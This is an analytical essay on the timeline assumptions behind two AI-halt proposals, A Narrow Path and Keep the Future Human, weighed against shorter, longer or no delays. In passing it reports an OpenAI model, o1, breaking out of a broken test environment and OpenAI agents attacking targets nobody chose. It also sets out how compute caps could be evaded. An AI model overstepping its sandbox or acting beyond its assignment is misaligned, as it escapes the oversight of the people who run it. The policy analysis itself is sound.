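# Short forecasts and long halts: the timeline premises of A Narrow Path and Keep the Future Human

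## The two plans and the question of time

*A Narrow Path*, by Miotti, davekasten and Tolga (2024), and *Keep the Future Human*, by Aguirre (2025), propose that governments stop companies from building artificial intelligence that surpasses human ability. Both say that companies could build such AI within years, and both call for governments to prevent it for much longer. *A Narrow Path* sets a minimum of twenty years, and *Keep the Future Human* gives no fixed end date.

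OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic openly aim to build AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly everything, and their leaders have signed a statement that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Miotti and Aguirre believe both the stated goal and the warning, and their proposals respond to them. Engineers train an AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, rather than writing its behavior line by line, and nobody can yet predict from those numbers what the system will do. Miotti and Aguirre conclude that nobody would be able to control a system much more intelligent than its makers. Many people dispute that conclusion, but the question of time arises even for a reader who accepts it.

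Andrea Miotti is the founder and director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. He announced *A Narrow Path* on 7 October 2024 with two co-authors who posted as davekasten and Tolga. *A Narrow Path* addresses policymakers, and ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* lists it among the organization's own work. *Keep the Future Human*, dated 5 March 2025, is an essay by Anthony Aguirre, a physics professor affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies. He wrote it for a much wider public, and its website has a ten-minute summary for people who will not spend two or three hours on the full text. Aguirre presents the essay as his own opinion, compatible with the institute's official position but not a statement of it.

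The two camps are friendly. The Future of Life Institute interviewed Miotti about his plan later the same month, in *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI* (2024). Aguirre endorses *A Narrow Path* in a footnote, and adds that it would take even more political will and coordination than his own proposal.

### Superintelligence, AGI and compute

Superintelligence, or ASI, means AI that far surpasses human ability across all domains, including the ability of groups of experts working together. Aguirre suggests imagining, as a bare minimum, a great many AI systems that are each more capable than the best human expert, run at a hundred times human speed, and coordinate extremely well. ControlAI defines superintelligence as systems more intelligent than all of humanity combined. The difference between these definitions is small compared with the uncertainty about when either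 kind of AI would arrive.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is harder to define. People often call it "human-level AI", but Aguirre finds that unhelpful because humans differ enormously in their ability at any given task, and an AI can be far better than us at arithmetic while still being worse at something else. He defines AGI as AI that combines high autonomy (it acts without supervision), high generality (it can take on almost any kind of task) and high intelligence (it does the tasks well), all at or above the level of top human experts. AlphaGo, which beat the best Go players, was highly intelligent but narrow. A self-driving car has autonomy but only one job. GPT-4, the OpenAI model of 2023, was general, but Aguirre does not rate it as strong in autonomy or intelligence. No single person meets the full standard, since nobody is a top expert in everything.

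The definition matters for forecasts. Aguirre's table lists "weak" AGI as a label for systems already on the market when he wrote, so a date for "AGI" means little unless the forecaster specifies which kind. The definition also explains why a plan to prevent superintelligence has to address AGI. A system that can do whatever top experts do can do AI research, and Aguirre expects such systems to design better successors until they reach superintelligence, unless somebody prevents it.

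Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI. It is measured here in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. Aguirre estimates that training a leading model takes 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. He estimates that if everyone on Earth worked nonstop, each doing one calculation every five seconds, this would take about a billion years.

A compute cap is a legal or hardware-enforced limit on computation. Aguirre proposes two. One limits the total compute behind any model's output to 10²⁷ FLOP, about fifty times the estimate he cites for training GPT-4. The other limits the speed at which a model runs to 10²⁰ FLOP per second, which is also his rough estimate of the speed OpenAI's o3 would have needed to solve a set of abstract puzzles as fast as a competent person. He admits that compute is only a proxy for capability, which is only a proxy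 for risk. Its advantages are that regulators can count it and that only a handful of companies make the specialized chips.

### What the plans would stop

*A Narrow Path* has three phases. In Phase 0, Safety, countries immediately pass laws and create institutions that should keep anyone from building superintelligence for the next twenty years. Phase 1, Stability, adds international institutions so that the restrictions survive rivalry between states and attempts by rogue developers. Phase 2, Flourishing, is largely scientific. Miotti wants researchers to learn to measure intelligence and predict what a system will be able to do before they build it, then use that knowledge to build powerful AI that people can control.

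ControlAI lists four laws that a country could pass now: a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence; a prohibition on dangerous capabilities that lead toward it (such as automated AI research and hacking); a requirement that companies show, before running an AI, that it will not use forbidden capabilities; and a licensing system for advanced development. Other AI work would continue. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Miotti predicts that, at current rates, AI will automate the vast majority of labor even in a society without superintelligence. But the prohibition on automated AI research would probably also affect the everyday business of AI companies, well before any of them had built a superintelligence.

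Aguirre relies on the compute caps to prevent superintelligence, and mainly on liability and licensing to control AGI. Nobody may train or run a model above the caps until an international agreement raises them. He doesn't rely mainly on a cap for AGI because he thinks it would have to be quite low to prevent AGI powerful enough to do serious damage. Companies that build systems with all three of his properties would face strict liability, meaning they would be liable for harm their product does even if nobody proves negligence. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence. A national authority would have to approve a safety plan before training began, and before release the developer would have to present a safety case, a documented argument that the risk of major harm stays below an authorized level.

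Aguirre describes the package as a prohibition on full AGI and superintelligence, but his rules would allow a company to develop AGI below the caps if it met the other requirements. He expects and hopes that companies will not develop it until they can make it trustworthy and controllable.

Keep the Future Human would leave legal what it calls Tool AI, which is capable AI that stays under human control because it lacks the full combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. Narrow systems for science could be superhuman at their one task, and general assistants could work at human level so long as people kept the important decisions. Both proposals ask for a halt, meaning an enforced stop on building AGI or superintelligence while other AI development continues.

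### Arrival, lead time and duration

The plans' short timelines seem at odds with the slow work they prescribe. Miotti gives three to fifteen years for superintelligence, and Aguirre writes of years rather than decades. Yet they call for new regulators, a treaty between rival powers, and an international agency modeled on the one that oversees nuclear technology. Miotti's plan also needs a science that does not exist yet. Aguirre notes that the European Union's AI Act took about three and a half years to get from proposal to entry into force, and warns that regulation may take more time than is available. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Miotti grants that even five to ten years is a challenging deadline for governments.

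A skeptic can ask why the plans prescribe institutions that take decades to build when superintelligence may be three years away. A skeptic can also ask how urgent the matter is if there are decades to build them.

These questions conflate three lengths of time. The arrival estimate is how long it will take someone to build AGI or superintelligence if nobody intervenes. The lead time is how long governments need to adopt a halt and start enforcing it. The duration is how long the halt should last once it is in force.

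A short arrival estimate and a long duration do not contradict each other. A doctor can believe that a patient will die within a week without treatment and still prescribe six months of treatment. Similarly, the arrival estimates in the two plans apply if governments do nothing, while the durations apply if governments have acted and succeeded. The right duration depends on how long people need to build the institutions and learn to control the technology. Faster progress toward superintelligence does not shorten that work, and if anything leaves more of it unfinished when the halt begins.

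The plans in A Narrow Path and Keep the Future Human can work only if the halt takes effect before the AI they are meant to prevent is built, and then lasts.

Suppose that without intervention someone would build superintelligence in five years, that governments need four years to put a halt into force, and that the halt is meant to last twenty. The halt begins in year 4, with a year to spare, and runs to year 24. Superintelligence does not arrive in year 5, but this doesn't make the forecast wrong, because it only concerned a world without the halt.

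If the lead time is six years instead of four and everything else stays the same, superintelligence arrives in year 5, a year before the halt would have started. The two extra years of delay make the twenty-year halt useless, and a fifty-year halt would do no better.

If the halt starts on time, in year 4, developers are one year short of superintelligence when it begins. They could be closer by the time it ends in year 24, because the kind of halt these plans describe does not freeze everything relevant. Chips get cheaper and researchers find methods that need less compute, so the remaining year of work could shrink to months, or to a project small enough to hide. Aguirre concedes that compute caps will become harder to maintain over the next decade for this sort of reason, and that regulators may have to lower them. A twenty-year halt written into law will last twenty years only if somebody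 keeps enforcing it as enforcement gets harder.

Real cases are more complicated than the invented one in at least three ways. First, both the arrival date and the lead time are uncertain, so whether a halt can be ready before superintelligence arrives is a matter of probability. A halt that takes four years to set up succeeds if superintelligence is ten years away and fails if it is three years away, and Miotti's range includes both.

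It is also unclear when a halt begins. Both plans put quick measures first. ControlAI wants individual countries to legislate before there is enough consensus for a treaty. In Aguirre's worked example, the US executive branch starts by asking companies to cease any new training run that might exceed the cap. Registration and hardware rules follow within about a year, and then an agreement with China and the other countries that make advanced chips. This sequence is a large part of the answer to the skeptic, because governments are supposed to build the slow institutions during the halt rather than before it. But Aguirre also observes that developers can generally get around a local ban by moving elsewhere. Strictly speaking, then, the lead time runs until the halt covers everyone able to build the AI it prohibits, which an American request to American companies would not achieve by itself.

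Finally, the lead time may depend on how close superintelligence seems. Aguirre thinks the missing ingredient is political will. If it comes in time, he expects it to come from a widespread realization of what companies are doing, prompted by either intense advocacy or a significant AI-caused disaster. If he is right, governments could move much faster in the last years before superintelligence than they did on the AI Act. But this is a hope about how people react to danger, and a plan that depends on it has little room for error.

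Whether the urgency and the patience fit together therefore depends on three factual tests. The forecast test is whether the short arrival estimates have held up since 2024. Evidence that superintelligence is very close would support the case for urgency but make the plans harder to carry out. The start test is whether governments could get a halt into force, across all the countries that matter, before someone builds what it forbids. The endurance test is whether enforcement could then survive years of cheaper chips, better methods, and changes of government in every country that had agreed to the halt.

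## A Narrow Path: arrival in three to fifteen years, a halt of at least twenty

*A Narrow Path* puts superintelligence three to fifteen years away and calls for a halt of at least twenty years. On lead time, the executive summary that Miotti and colleagues posted says only that countries should act "immediately".

### Where the estimate comes from

Gus Docker, who hosts the Future of Life Institute podcast, asked Miotti what the arrival estimate was based on. Miotti said it combines the estimates of people in the field. For the low end, he cited a then-recent blog post by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Miotti read it as putting superintelligence roughly three years away, or a little more.

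The high end of fifteen years is his rough allowance for slower progress if scaling, the practice of improving AI by training it with more computing power and data, slows down or becomes less effective. He expects that better algorithms and other advances would still bring gains in that case.

Neither end of the range is very firm. Altman knows more than outsiders about what his company is developing, but he has a commercial reason to make superintelligence sound near. Nothing in Miotti's argument about slower scaling supports fifteen years over ten or thirty. He also gives no probabilities for the range in the interview, so a listener can't tell whether he thinks three years is likely or just possible.

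A reader on LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on AI risk post, made a similar complaint about sourcing in the plan's introduction. Replying to Miotti and colleagues, the reader checked the introduction's factual claims and judged about half of them accurate. The footnote for the claim that people can already create AI that rivals humanity led to a 2023 *Scientific American* article whose writer gave ChatGPT an IQ test, on which it scored 155. The reader found no source for the claim that creating superintelligence would cost only tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. The reader still thought the first claim likely true and the second possibly true, and found the claim that political leaders and scientists acknowledge the danger mostly well supported.

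The dispute most relevant to timing is over the claim in the introduction to A Narrow Path that AI companies publicly treat superintelligence as a matter of "when" and not "if". The paper cites an essay by Avital Balwit, chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, and an OpenAI announcement of research grants, which said that superintelligence could arrive within ten years. The first reader accepted these sources, but another replied that Balwit wrote in a personal capacity and that both texts are full of words like "possibility" and "could". That objection seems right. OpenAI's ten-year figure falls within Miotti's range of three to fifteen years, but the announcement presents superintelligence as a possibility, while the introduction treats it as a certainty.

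The first reader considered the sourcing fairly standard for advocacy and no worse than in other writing on AI policy. More importantly, Miotti's argument for acting does not depend on certainty. A serious chance that someone will build superintelligence within fifteen years is enough, if nobody knows how to control it.

He makes roughly this point himself when he says that the exact date does not matter much. If superintelligence comes in three years, we are in real trouble, and if it comes in fifteen, we still are unless somebody has planned for it. His main concerns are that nobody has solved the problem of controlling such systems and that governments are so slow that even the later date is a tight deadline.

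This is a good argument for starting now, but a weaker guide to which measures to start with. With three years left, only measures that a few governments can adopt quickly would be useful, perhaps before negotiating with their rivals. With fifteen years left, governments could agree on a treaty first and base their national laws on it. Because the timing is uncertain, Miotti plans for the short end of his range, which is why the national prohibitions come first.

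### Why twenty years

Docker asked why the halt should last twenty years and not five or fifty. Miotti called the number a "forcing function". In his experience, policy ideas tend to be vague, and when a measure sounds as though it would help a bit, nobody asks how much. Writing down a number forced the authors to ask whether they would expect all the measures together to stop superintelligence for twenty years. Miotti compared this to working through a mathematical proof.

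A law that limits the size of any single training run would probably reduce the danger, and a proposal that promised only that could stop there. But A Narrow Path calls for a halt of at least twenty years, and the law fails that standard if a company can quietly gather enough chips to break the limit in an afternoon, or if researchers find methods by year eight that produce superintelligence from a run below the limit. A Narrow Path therefore has to add a second measure for the chips, a third for the methods, and more until there is no obvious way around the package.

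That explains why the plan needs a number, but ten or thirty would force the same discipline. Miotti gives two reasons for choosing twenty in particular. Governments are slow, and people who plan large projects reliably underestimate how long they will take (the planning fallacy). He thinks that those who know how long it takes to build institutions, or to lay the foundations of a science, generally suspect that twenty years is too short. He allows that governments could finish sooner if they hurried, but he doesn't want to rely on that because missing the deadline would be unacceptable.

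These considerations favor a long halt over a short one, but they don't establish how long it should be. A margin for delays has to be added to an estimate of how long the work will take. Miotti could have said, for instance, that he expects the treaty to take six years and the science eight, and that he adds six for delays. He gives no such breakdown in the interview, so twenty years is best understood as a round number that he considers prudent.

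Docker also suggested a different principle: nobody should develop superintelligence until people have solved the problem of understanding and aligning it, and twenty years is simply something definite to rally around. Miotti agreed. Under this principle, the halt ends when people solve the problem, even if that takes more than twenty years.

### What Phase 0 would forbid

*A Narrow Path* puts all the measures that should begin at once in Phase 0. They follow from four conditions: no AIs that improve other AIs, no AIs capable of breaking out of their environment, no unbounded AIs, and a limit on the general intelligence of AI systems. ControlAI has kept campaigning for similar measures, and its *What is AI Extinction Risk?* calls for restrictions on the key capabilities that make superintelligence possible.

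The ban on AIs improving AIs is meant to stop AI systems from designing ever better successors faster than people can follow. Miotti's clear example of what the rule should prevent is GPT-4 considerably helping to develop GPT-5. He does not want to stop people from improving AI, or ordinary programs from optimizing other ordinary programs. To make this distinction, A Narrow Path coins the term "found systems" for AI that engineers obtain through mathematical optimization instead of writing it by hand. The rule forbids found systems from improving found systems. An AI company could still use AI to transcribe its meetings, and Miotti told Docker that the rule would not cover Nvidia's use of AI to design chips.

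The ban on escape covers systems that can get out of the virtual or physical environment their developers put them in. Miotti had thought this could happen soon, but he was surprised when OpenAI reported something like it in September 2024, while he was working on the policy. OpenAI's testers had given a model called o1 a computer security exercise that was too broken to solve as intended. The model gained access to the machine running the exercise, started a new copy of the environment, and solved the problem there. It did not leave the server, and people disagree about whether this counts as breaking out. Miotti sees this disagreement as a reason to have outside inspectors, not the company, decide such cases under clear rules.

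He calls both bans necessary conditions because either capability would defeat every other limit. Suppose a regulator tests and approves a model, then caps the computing power it may use. If the model can improve itself, the system running is no longer the one the regulator tested, and it may have found ways to do far more with the same computing power. If it can escape, it may gain access to computers that nobody is monitoring.

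The twenty-year standard needs the ban on self-improvement for another reason. Any estimate of how long a set of limits will hold depends on an assumption about how fast researchers will find ways around them. If human researchers would need twenty years to find a way to build a forbidden system within the limits, AI researchers working many times faster might need two.

An unbounded AI is one whose developers cannot say in advance what it will be able to do. Engineers calculate the load a bridge can bear before anyone drives over it, and Miotti wants AI developers to do something comparable. This is fairly easy for narrow systems. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is superhuman at its task, but its developers can be confident that it will produce only protein structures. Bounding general systems is harder, though Miotti thinks it is possible, at least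 short of superintelligence. A developer might show that a model has no knowledge of chemistry because its training data contained none. Without a demonstration of this kind, a regulator cannot tell whether a system is capable of escape or self-improvement.

The fourth condition, the limit on general intelligence, depends on licensing. David Wood, who chaired a webinar about the plan with Miotti, lists three kinds of license in *Preventing unsafe superintelligence* (2024), a post on his blog dw2: one for training, one for computing power and one for applications. Miotti would also cap the computing power in any one data center. The cap would create what arms controllers call a breakout time, the time between deciding to break the rules and succeeding. Anyone who wanted to train a forbidden model would first have to smuggle in more chips, which Miotti expects would take years. He says governments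 could impose this cap now, without new technology.

Because computing power is an imperfect measure of what a system can do, Miotti adds a test of performance. Governments would compare AI systems with remote workers on the same tasks. A system that outperformed the workers would count as crossing the computing threshold, however little computing power it had used. Miotti offers this as protection against a breakthrough in methods, which is the most obvious way a limit written in 2024 could become obsolete.

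### The cost of the self-improvement rule

A reader on LessWrong told Miotti and colleagues that the ban on AIs improving AIs did not belong in a safety plan. The reader thought the ban guarded against few dangers that the other conditions missed, and that it would be either too unpopular to implement or, if governments softened it, too weak to be useful. In the reader's view, a less demanding plan with only the other three conditions would be more attractive.

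The authors answered that, because of how they define found systems, the rule applies to only a very small subset of AI activities and leaves most harmless software alone. The reply was that the definition covers ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system, since optimization produces all of them, and that the rule was therefore still fairly onerous.

The rule may well leave most software untouched, but it does cover tools that AI companies most want to use in their own research. Miotti acknowledged in the interview that OpenAI and Anthropic were already using their models to speed up their engineers. The boundary is also unclear. The plan would forbid AI to play a major role in improving AI but would allow trivial help such as correcting typos. A programmer who has an AI draft a function and then edits it is somewhere in between, and a company may have thousands of such programmers.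 Miotti accepts that this is a spectrum and would leave the edge cases to the courts, but courts are slow, and AI companies would have a strong incentive to test the boundary while they waited.

The reader's other point, that the rule adds little protection, is less convincing if the plan is meant to hold for twenty years. Without the rule, the other conditions could perhaps prevent an accident next year, but they would be unlikely to last two decades while AI systems searched for better methods at machine speed. Someone who drops the rule to save the rest of the plan should probably also drop the twenty-year goal.

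The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has proposed an intermediate option, a policy of "pacing" automated AI research. Regulators would specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that exceeded a threshold would have incentives to move resources from those activities into spreading the benefits of existing AI or making further automation safer. Companies would find this much easier to accept than a ban. But it requires somebody to notice the dangerous acceleration early enough to respond, whereas Miotti's rule is meant to prevent it from starting.

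### What people would do with the time

Phase 0 is supposed to hold off superintelligence while people carry out the other two phases. For Phase 1, Miotti proposes an International AI Safety Commission, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would track stocks of computing power, check that countries license and monitor their own developers, and let countries inspect each other.

Miotti also wants a joint laboratory called GUARD, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development, which would do advanced research under security comparable to that of a national defense program. Private companies would not be allowed to do this research, but the countries that had signed the agreement would share any results that proved safe. This is meant to give them a reason to join and less reason to race ahead alone. Docker wondered whether a country like Nigeria would receive much, since a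 discovery useful for medicine may also help someone make pathogens. Miotti granted that controllable AI could still be misused, and said that GUARD might have to release some results only to governments.

Phase 1 also covers non-proliferation, which means keeping the most dangerous systems from spreading. Miotti argues that the more people have access to dangerous AI, the more surveillance it takes to control it, a point his civil liberties critics should take seriously. If governments act while these systems are confined to a few large data centers, they can monitor those and leave private homes alone, but once the technology is everywhere, the remaining options are much more invasive. A late start could therefore make the halt harsher as well as less likely to work.

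Phase 2 has to produce a science of intelligence. There is currently no unit for measuring intelligence, so nobody can say that one AI system is as intelligent as two humans or ten mice. Miotti compares this to temperature before the thermometer, when experimenters could only record that hot water felt different from cold. He wants researchers to begin with crude comparisons between AI and human workers, refine them into reliable measurements, and then develop a predictive theory. Developers could then specify what an AI must never do and show that it won't. Engineers already prove mathematically that certain software meets its specification, including some software for military helicopters and nuclear plants. This is expensive, but Miotti thinks AI can make it cheaper, and he points to AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for proving theorems.

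That suggestion is a little hard to reconcile with Phase 0. AlphaProof is also a found system, and if a successor to it helped scientists design a better general AI, someone would have to decide whether one AI was improving another.

Docker raised a broader doubt about Phase 2, noting that engineers have often built things first and understood them later. People tinkered with steam engines, some of the engines failed, and the theory came afterward. Miotti answers that an exploding factory is a tragedy other people can learn from, while a failure with superintelligence might leave nobody to learn. The makers of the first atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. They could calculate whether it would because they had a theory of nuclear physics, and AI developers have no comparable theory.

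This answers whether to wait for the theory, but not how long the wait would be. If scientists usually learn by building, a ban on building the most advanced systems could slow the science that is supposed to end the ban. Miotti replies that researchers can learn plenty from weaker systems, which they could test against people today. He may be right, but while a treaty at least resembles things governments have done before, nobody has experience of how long a science of intelligence takes.

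The order of the phases makes this uncertainty more pressing. In the executive summary, humanity turns to the scientific foundations once a stable international system is in place. Read strictly, this leaves only eight of the twenty years for the science if building the institutions takes twelve. But in the interview Miotti urges governments and researchers to start on measurement right away, and he includes the scientific foundations among the things that might be finished in under twenty years. It therefore makes more sense to read the phases as overlapping, with Phase 0 protecting all of the work at once.

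Miotti hopes to have transformative AI by the end of Phase 2, powerful enough to automate a great deal of labor and research but still a tool under human control. If Phase 1 succeeds, its institutions would continue to prevent superintelligence after the twenty years are over.

### How much delay the halt would buy

If the halt had taken full effect when A Narrow Path was published in October 2024, which is unrealistic, it would last until at least October 2044. It would delay superintelligence by at least seventeen years if superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2027 (year 3), and by at least five years if it would otherwise have arrived in 2039 (year 15).

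These are minimums because they assume that superintelligence appears as soon as the halt ends, which would happen if chips and methods improved so much during the halt that no work remained. If the halt instead froze progress completely, developers would still have all of their original three or fifteen years of work ahead of them in 2044, and the delay would be the full twenty years whatever the original date.

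| Arrival without a halt | Delay if no work remains when the halt ends | Delay if all the work remains |
|---|---|---|
| Year 3 | 17 years | 20 years |
| Year 9 | 11 years | 20 years |
| Year 15 | 5 years | 20 years |

The real figure would lie somewhere between the two columns. The difference between them is small for an early arrival date, because little work was left, but large for a late one. In that case, the value of the halt depends heavily on whether it slows the underlying research or only the final step.

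The minimum delay equals the year the halt starts plus twenty, minus the year superintelligence would otherwise have arrived, provided that the halt starts first. A later start therefore makes the minimum delay longer. If the halt began in year 2, it would end in year 22, and the minimum would rise to nineteen years in the three-year case and seven in the fifteen-year case. This isn't a reason to wait, since in the three-year case governments would have only a year to spare.

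Miotti's claim that the date matters little therefore holds only for the decision to start. The minimum benefit is more than three times as large at the three-year end of his range as at the fifteen-year end, but the three-year end also gives governments the least time to bring the halt into force. At the fifteen-year end, people would live under the restrictions for fifteen years before superintelligence would have appeared anyway. A critic could object that this is a lot to accept for five guaranteed years. Miotti could reply that nobody will know which case they are in until it is too late to choose, and that fifteen years without a plan would not produce the institutions or the science.

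### Forecast, target or design standard

The twenty years could be a forecast, a target, or a design standard, which is a load that a structure must be able to bear. An engineer can design a sea wall for a three-meter surge without predicting one, and the design is not at fault if the wall fails because the builders used half the concrete it required.

Miotti and colleagues use the twenty-year figure as a design standard, a target and something close to a forecast. They open their announcement by asking what response would solve the problem "for at least 20 years", which is a design standard, and Miotti's comparison with a mathematical proof supports that reading. He treats the figure as a target when he tells Docker that the goal of Phase 0 is to prevent superintelligence for at least twenty years. In the executive summary, he and his colleagues write that with correct execution their measures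 "should prevent anyone from developing artificial superintelligence for the next 20 years". That is close to a forecast, but the condition about execution makes it difficult to refute. If someone built superintelligence in year nine, they could say that a government had executed the plan badly.

A Narrow Path's central promise assumes that governments will execute the measures correctly and keep doing so through several elections, which is much of what a skeptic doubts. Nobody objects when engineers make the same assumption about how their designs will be executed, but a sea wall does not need a majority in parliament to stay up.

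A Narrow Path uses the same number, twenty years, both for how long it takes to build the institutions and the science and for how long the prohibitions can hold. Miotti means the first when he defends the number by saying that governments are slow and plans overrun, and the second when he calls it a forcing function. The two could differ. The science might take thirty years while the prohibitions hold for twenty, or it might take ten and leave the prohibitions in place longer than needed.

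The most consistent interpretation is that twenty years is a design standard for the prohibitions, chosen because the authors guess that the work can be done in that time. This is a sensible way to plan, but it requires them to show that the measures would last twenty years. In the interview, Miotti gives parts of that argument, such as the breakout time that a cap on data centers would create, but does not show that they add up to twenty years. Apart Research's *Moratorium on the development of general AI systems* (2025), a project from an event devoted to finding weaknesses in the plan, proposes improvements but still does not guarantee that superintelligence could be prevented for that long.

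## The case for a shorter delay, a longer one, or none

Miotti's twenty years is a guess about how long people need to build the institutions and the science, with a margin for delays. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants a much shorter delay of a year or two. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios about AI, wants about a decade, though at least one person who worked on its latest scenario would prefer more than twenty-five years. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not try to hold the technology back at all.

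People who favor a shorter delay, a longer one, or none disagree about how dangerous AI is. But much of their disagreement over length comes from what they would do with the time and how sure they want to be that superintelligence is safe before anyone builds it.

### A year or two

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says the pause people called for in 2023 made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively. He compares studying their alignment (whether an AI pursues what its makers intend) to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

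By September 2026 Amodei thought this had changed. AI was doing a growing share of the work of building its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. Such models are dangerous, but they are also worth studying. He believes that if slowing down gave companies "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and they used it to work on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would also use the time for testing, running AI companies more carefully, and interpretability, the science of what happens inside a model.

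This is a good argument for having time at the right moment, because researchers may learn more from a year with systems that already misbehave in interesting ways than from ten years with systems that don't. But Amodei does not explain why the work should take a year or two. He may have chosen that figure partly because of how much time he thinks democracies can safely take, since he also wants companies to keep training models and the United States to keep its lead over China.

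The measures he has proposed so far would probably cause a shorter delay than that. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, suggests a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen it. Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project modeled the effect in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* and estimates that the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide distributions, and Lifland generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

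Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. Lifland estimates that this will gain two to four weeks if the company keeps it up throughout the period of rapid progress. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) is blunter in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's models remain once self-improvement takes off, which at 14 days each gives a total delay of twelve weeks.

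Lifland's larger objection is that even two years would be too short. He does not think researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI speeding up their work, and he thinks very low risk requires many years of slowdown. This doesn't strictly contradict Amodei's September essay, because a year or two might greatly reduce the risk and still leave it far above what Lifland would accept. But Amodei writes in the November essay that the right choices can make the risks very small, and the two disagree about that. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts that claim without arguing for it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz also asks Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined, which would separate his worry about China from his other reasons.

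### A decade of slower development

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario whose authors include Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. *AI 2040* presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction, and calls it Plan A. In it, the American and Chinese governments agree to slow down AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

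Under Plan A, unlike a halt, companies would keep developing more capable systems. Several companies in several countries would scale up slowly under a verified agreement, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). They would disclose everything about their work except the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and outsiders could then check their safety claims. Larsen wants the transition to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

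The delay has more uses here than in Amodei's essay. Researchers would work on alignment, governments could make policy, workers would have longer to adjust to losing their jobs, and the technology would spread across more companies and countries so that nobody could use it to seize control. Some of these problems would remain even if somebody solved alignment tomorrow. For example, governments would still need time to respond to mass unemployment.

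Kokotajlo believes that alignment is probably solvable with enough time, according to the interview summary *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. That doesn't explain why ten years is enough, but commenters on the announcement offered two explanations. One thinks the authors expect the agreement to fall apart eventually, so slowing down helps only if alignment research gets ahead of AI research in general before then. Another thinks they preferred Plan A to a longer stop partly because they couldn't see what people would do differently with the additional years. Both are readers' accounts, but together they make a reasonable case for a decade, because the research has to be done while the agreement lasts and there is little reason to ask for years that no one knows how to use.

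A gradual slowdown also lets researchers study each new level of capability before anyone moves to the next. *A Narrow Path* lacks this benefit. After twenty years, researchers would still face the first attempt to build something stronger than the systems they had been allowed to study. But Plan A takes the world to superintelligence on a schedule. If alignment turns out to be harder than the plan assumes, somebody has to stop the process in, say, 2038, when superintelligence is close and the systems are already very powerful.

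### Longer than twenty years

Some people in the same discussion think a decade is far too short. An employee of Lightcone, the organization that runs LessWrong, had worked on the scenario for months and praised it, but would rather try for a delay of more than twenty-five years. The AI Futures Project includes such an option, called Plan S, and one of the authors conceded that it might even be better than Plan A. The Lightcone employee also suggested letting algorithms improve while governments tightly restrict the supply of computing power, and thought this alone would often add 15 to 30 years.

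One commenter suggested using a long delay to enhance human intelligence, then leaving the decision about superintelligence to the smarter people who result. The commenter thought we may be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon. If so, more years of the same research by the same kind of researcher won't help much.

Bostrom attributes a similar idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book argues that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. They want a treaty with no end date and suggest that genetically engineered geniuses might eventually help humanity through the transition.

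On this view 20 years is too short, because even the earliest enhanced children, born in the first year of the halt, would be only about 19 when it ended. The author who replied in the discussion thought it almost impossible to raise the whole population's intelligence substantially within 30 years, and very unlikely even within 60. Enhanced people might also race to build superintelligence and get there faster because they were smarter. The author considered enhancement only one of several ways for the world to become better prepared, along with better public reasoning, monitoring that preserves privacy, and a shift in the burden of proof.

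I think the doubt about enhancement is reasonable, but it doesn't rescue the number twenty.

Someone who thinks alignment is this hard has no grounds for choosing an end date and should prefer an exit condition, meaning something that must be true before governments may lift the halt. Aguirre sets no end date either, and his caps would stay in place until an international agreement raised them.

### No restriction at all

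In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reject the question. They treat AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, whose effects on the economy and society arrive over decades. After researchers develop better methods, companies have to turn them into products, and people and organizations have to change how they work, which is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Factory owners took decades to gain much from electric motors because they had to reorganize their factories around them.

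If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, society already has the time that the other proposals try to gain. They also think that restricting AI would do harm by concentrating it in a few hands, reducing competition, and leaving everyone exposed if the few approved systems failed. They want governments to build resilience instead, meaning the ability to withstand and recover from misuse and accidents, whoever causes them.

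The argument from slow adoption works well for unemployment and similar disruption, which can't happen until employers use AI, but less well for loss of control. The OpenAI agents that worried Amodei attacked outside targets without first being adopted by businesses. A dangerous system needs only one developer to run it, so slow adoption, such as the decades factories took to electrify, offers little protection. Narayanan and Kapoor argue separately that ordinary security and oversight can keep AI under control. The history of electricity can't settle whether that holds for systems far more capable than people, which is the original dispute about superintelligence.

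### How long the work takes

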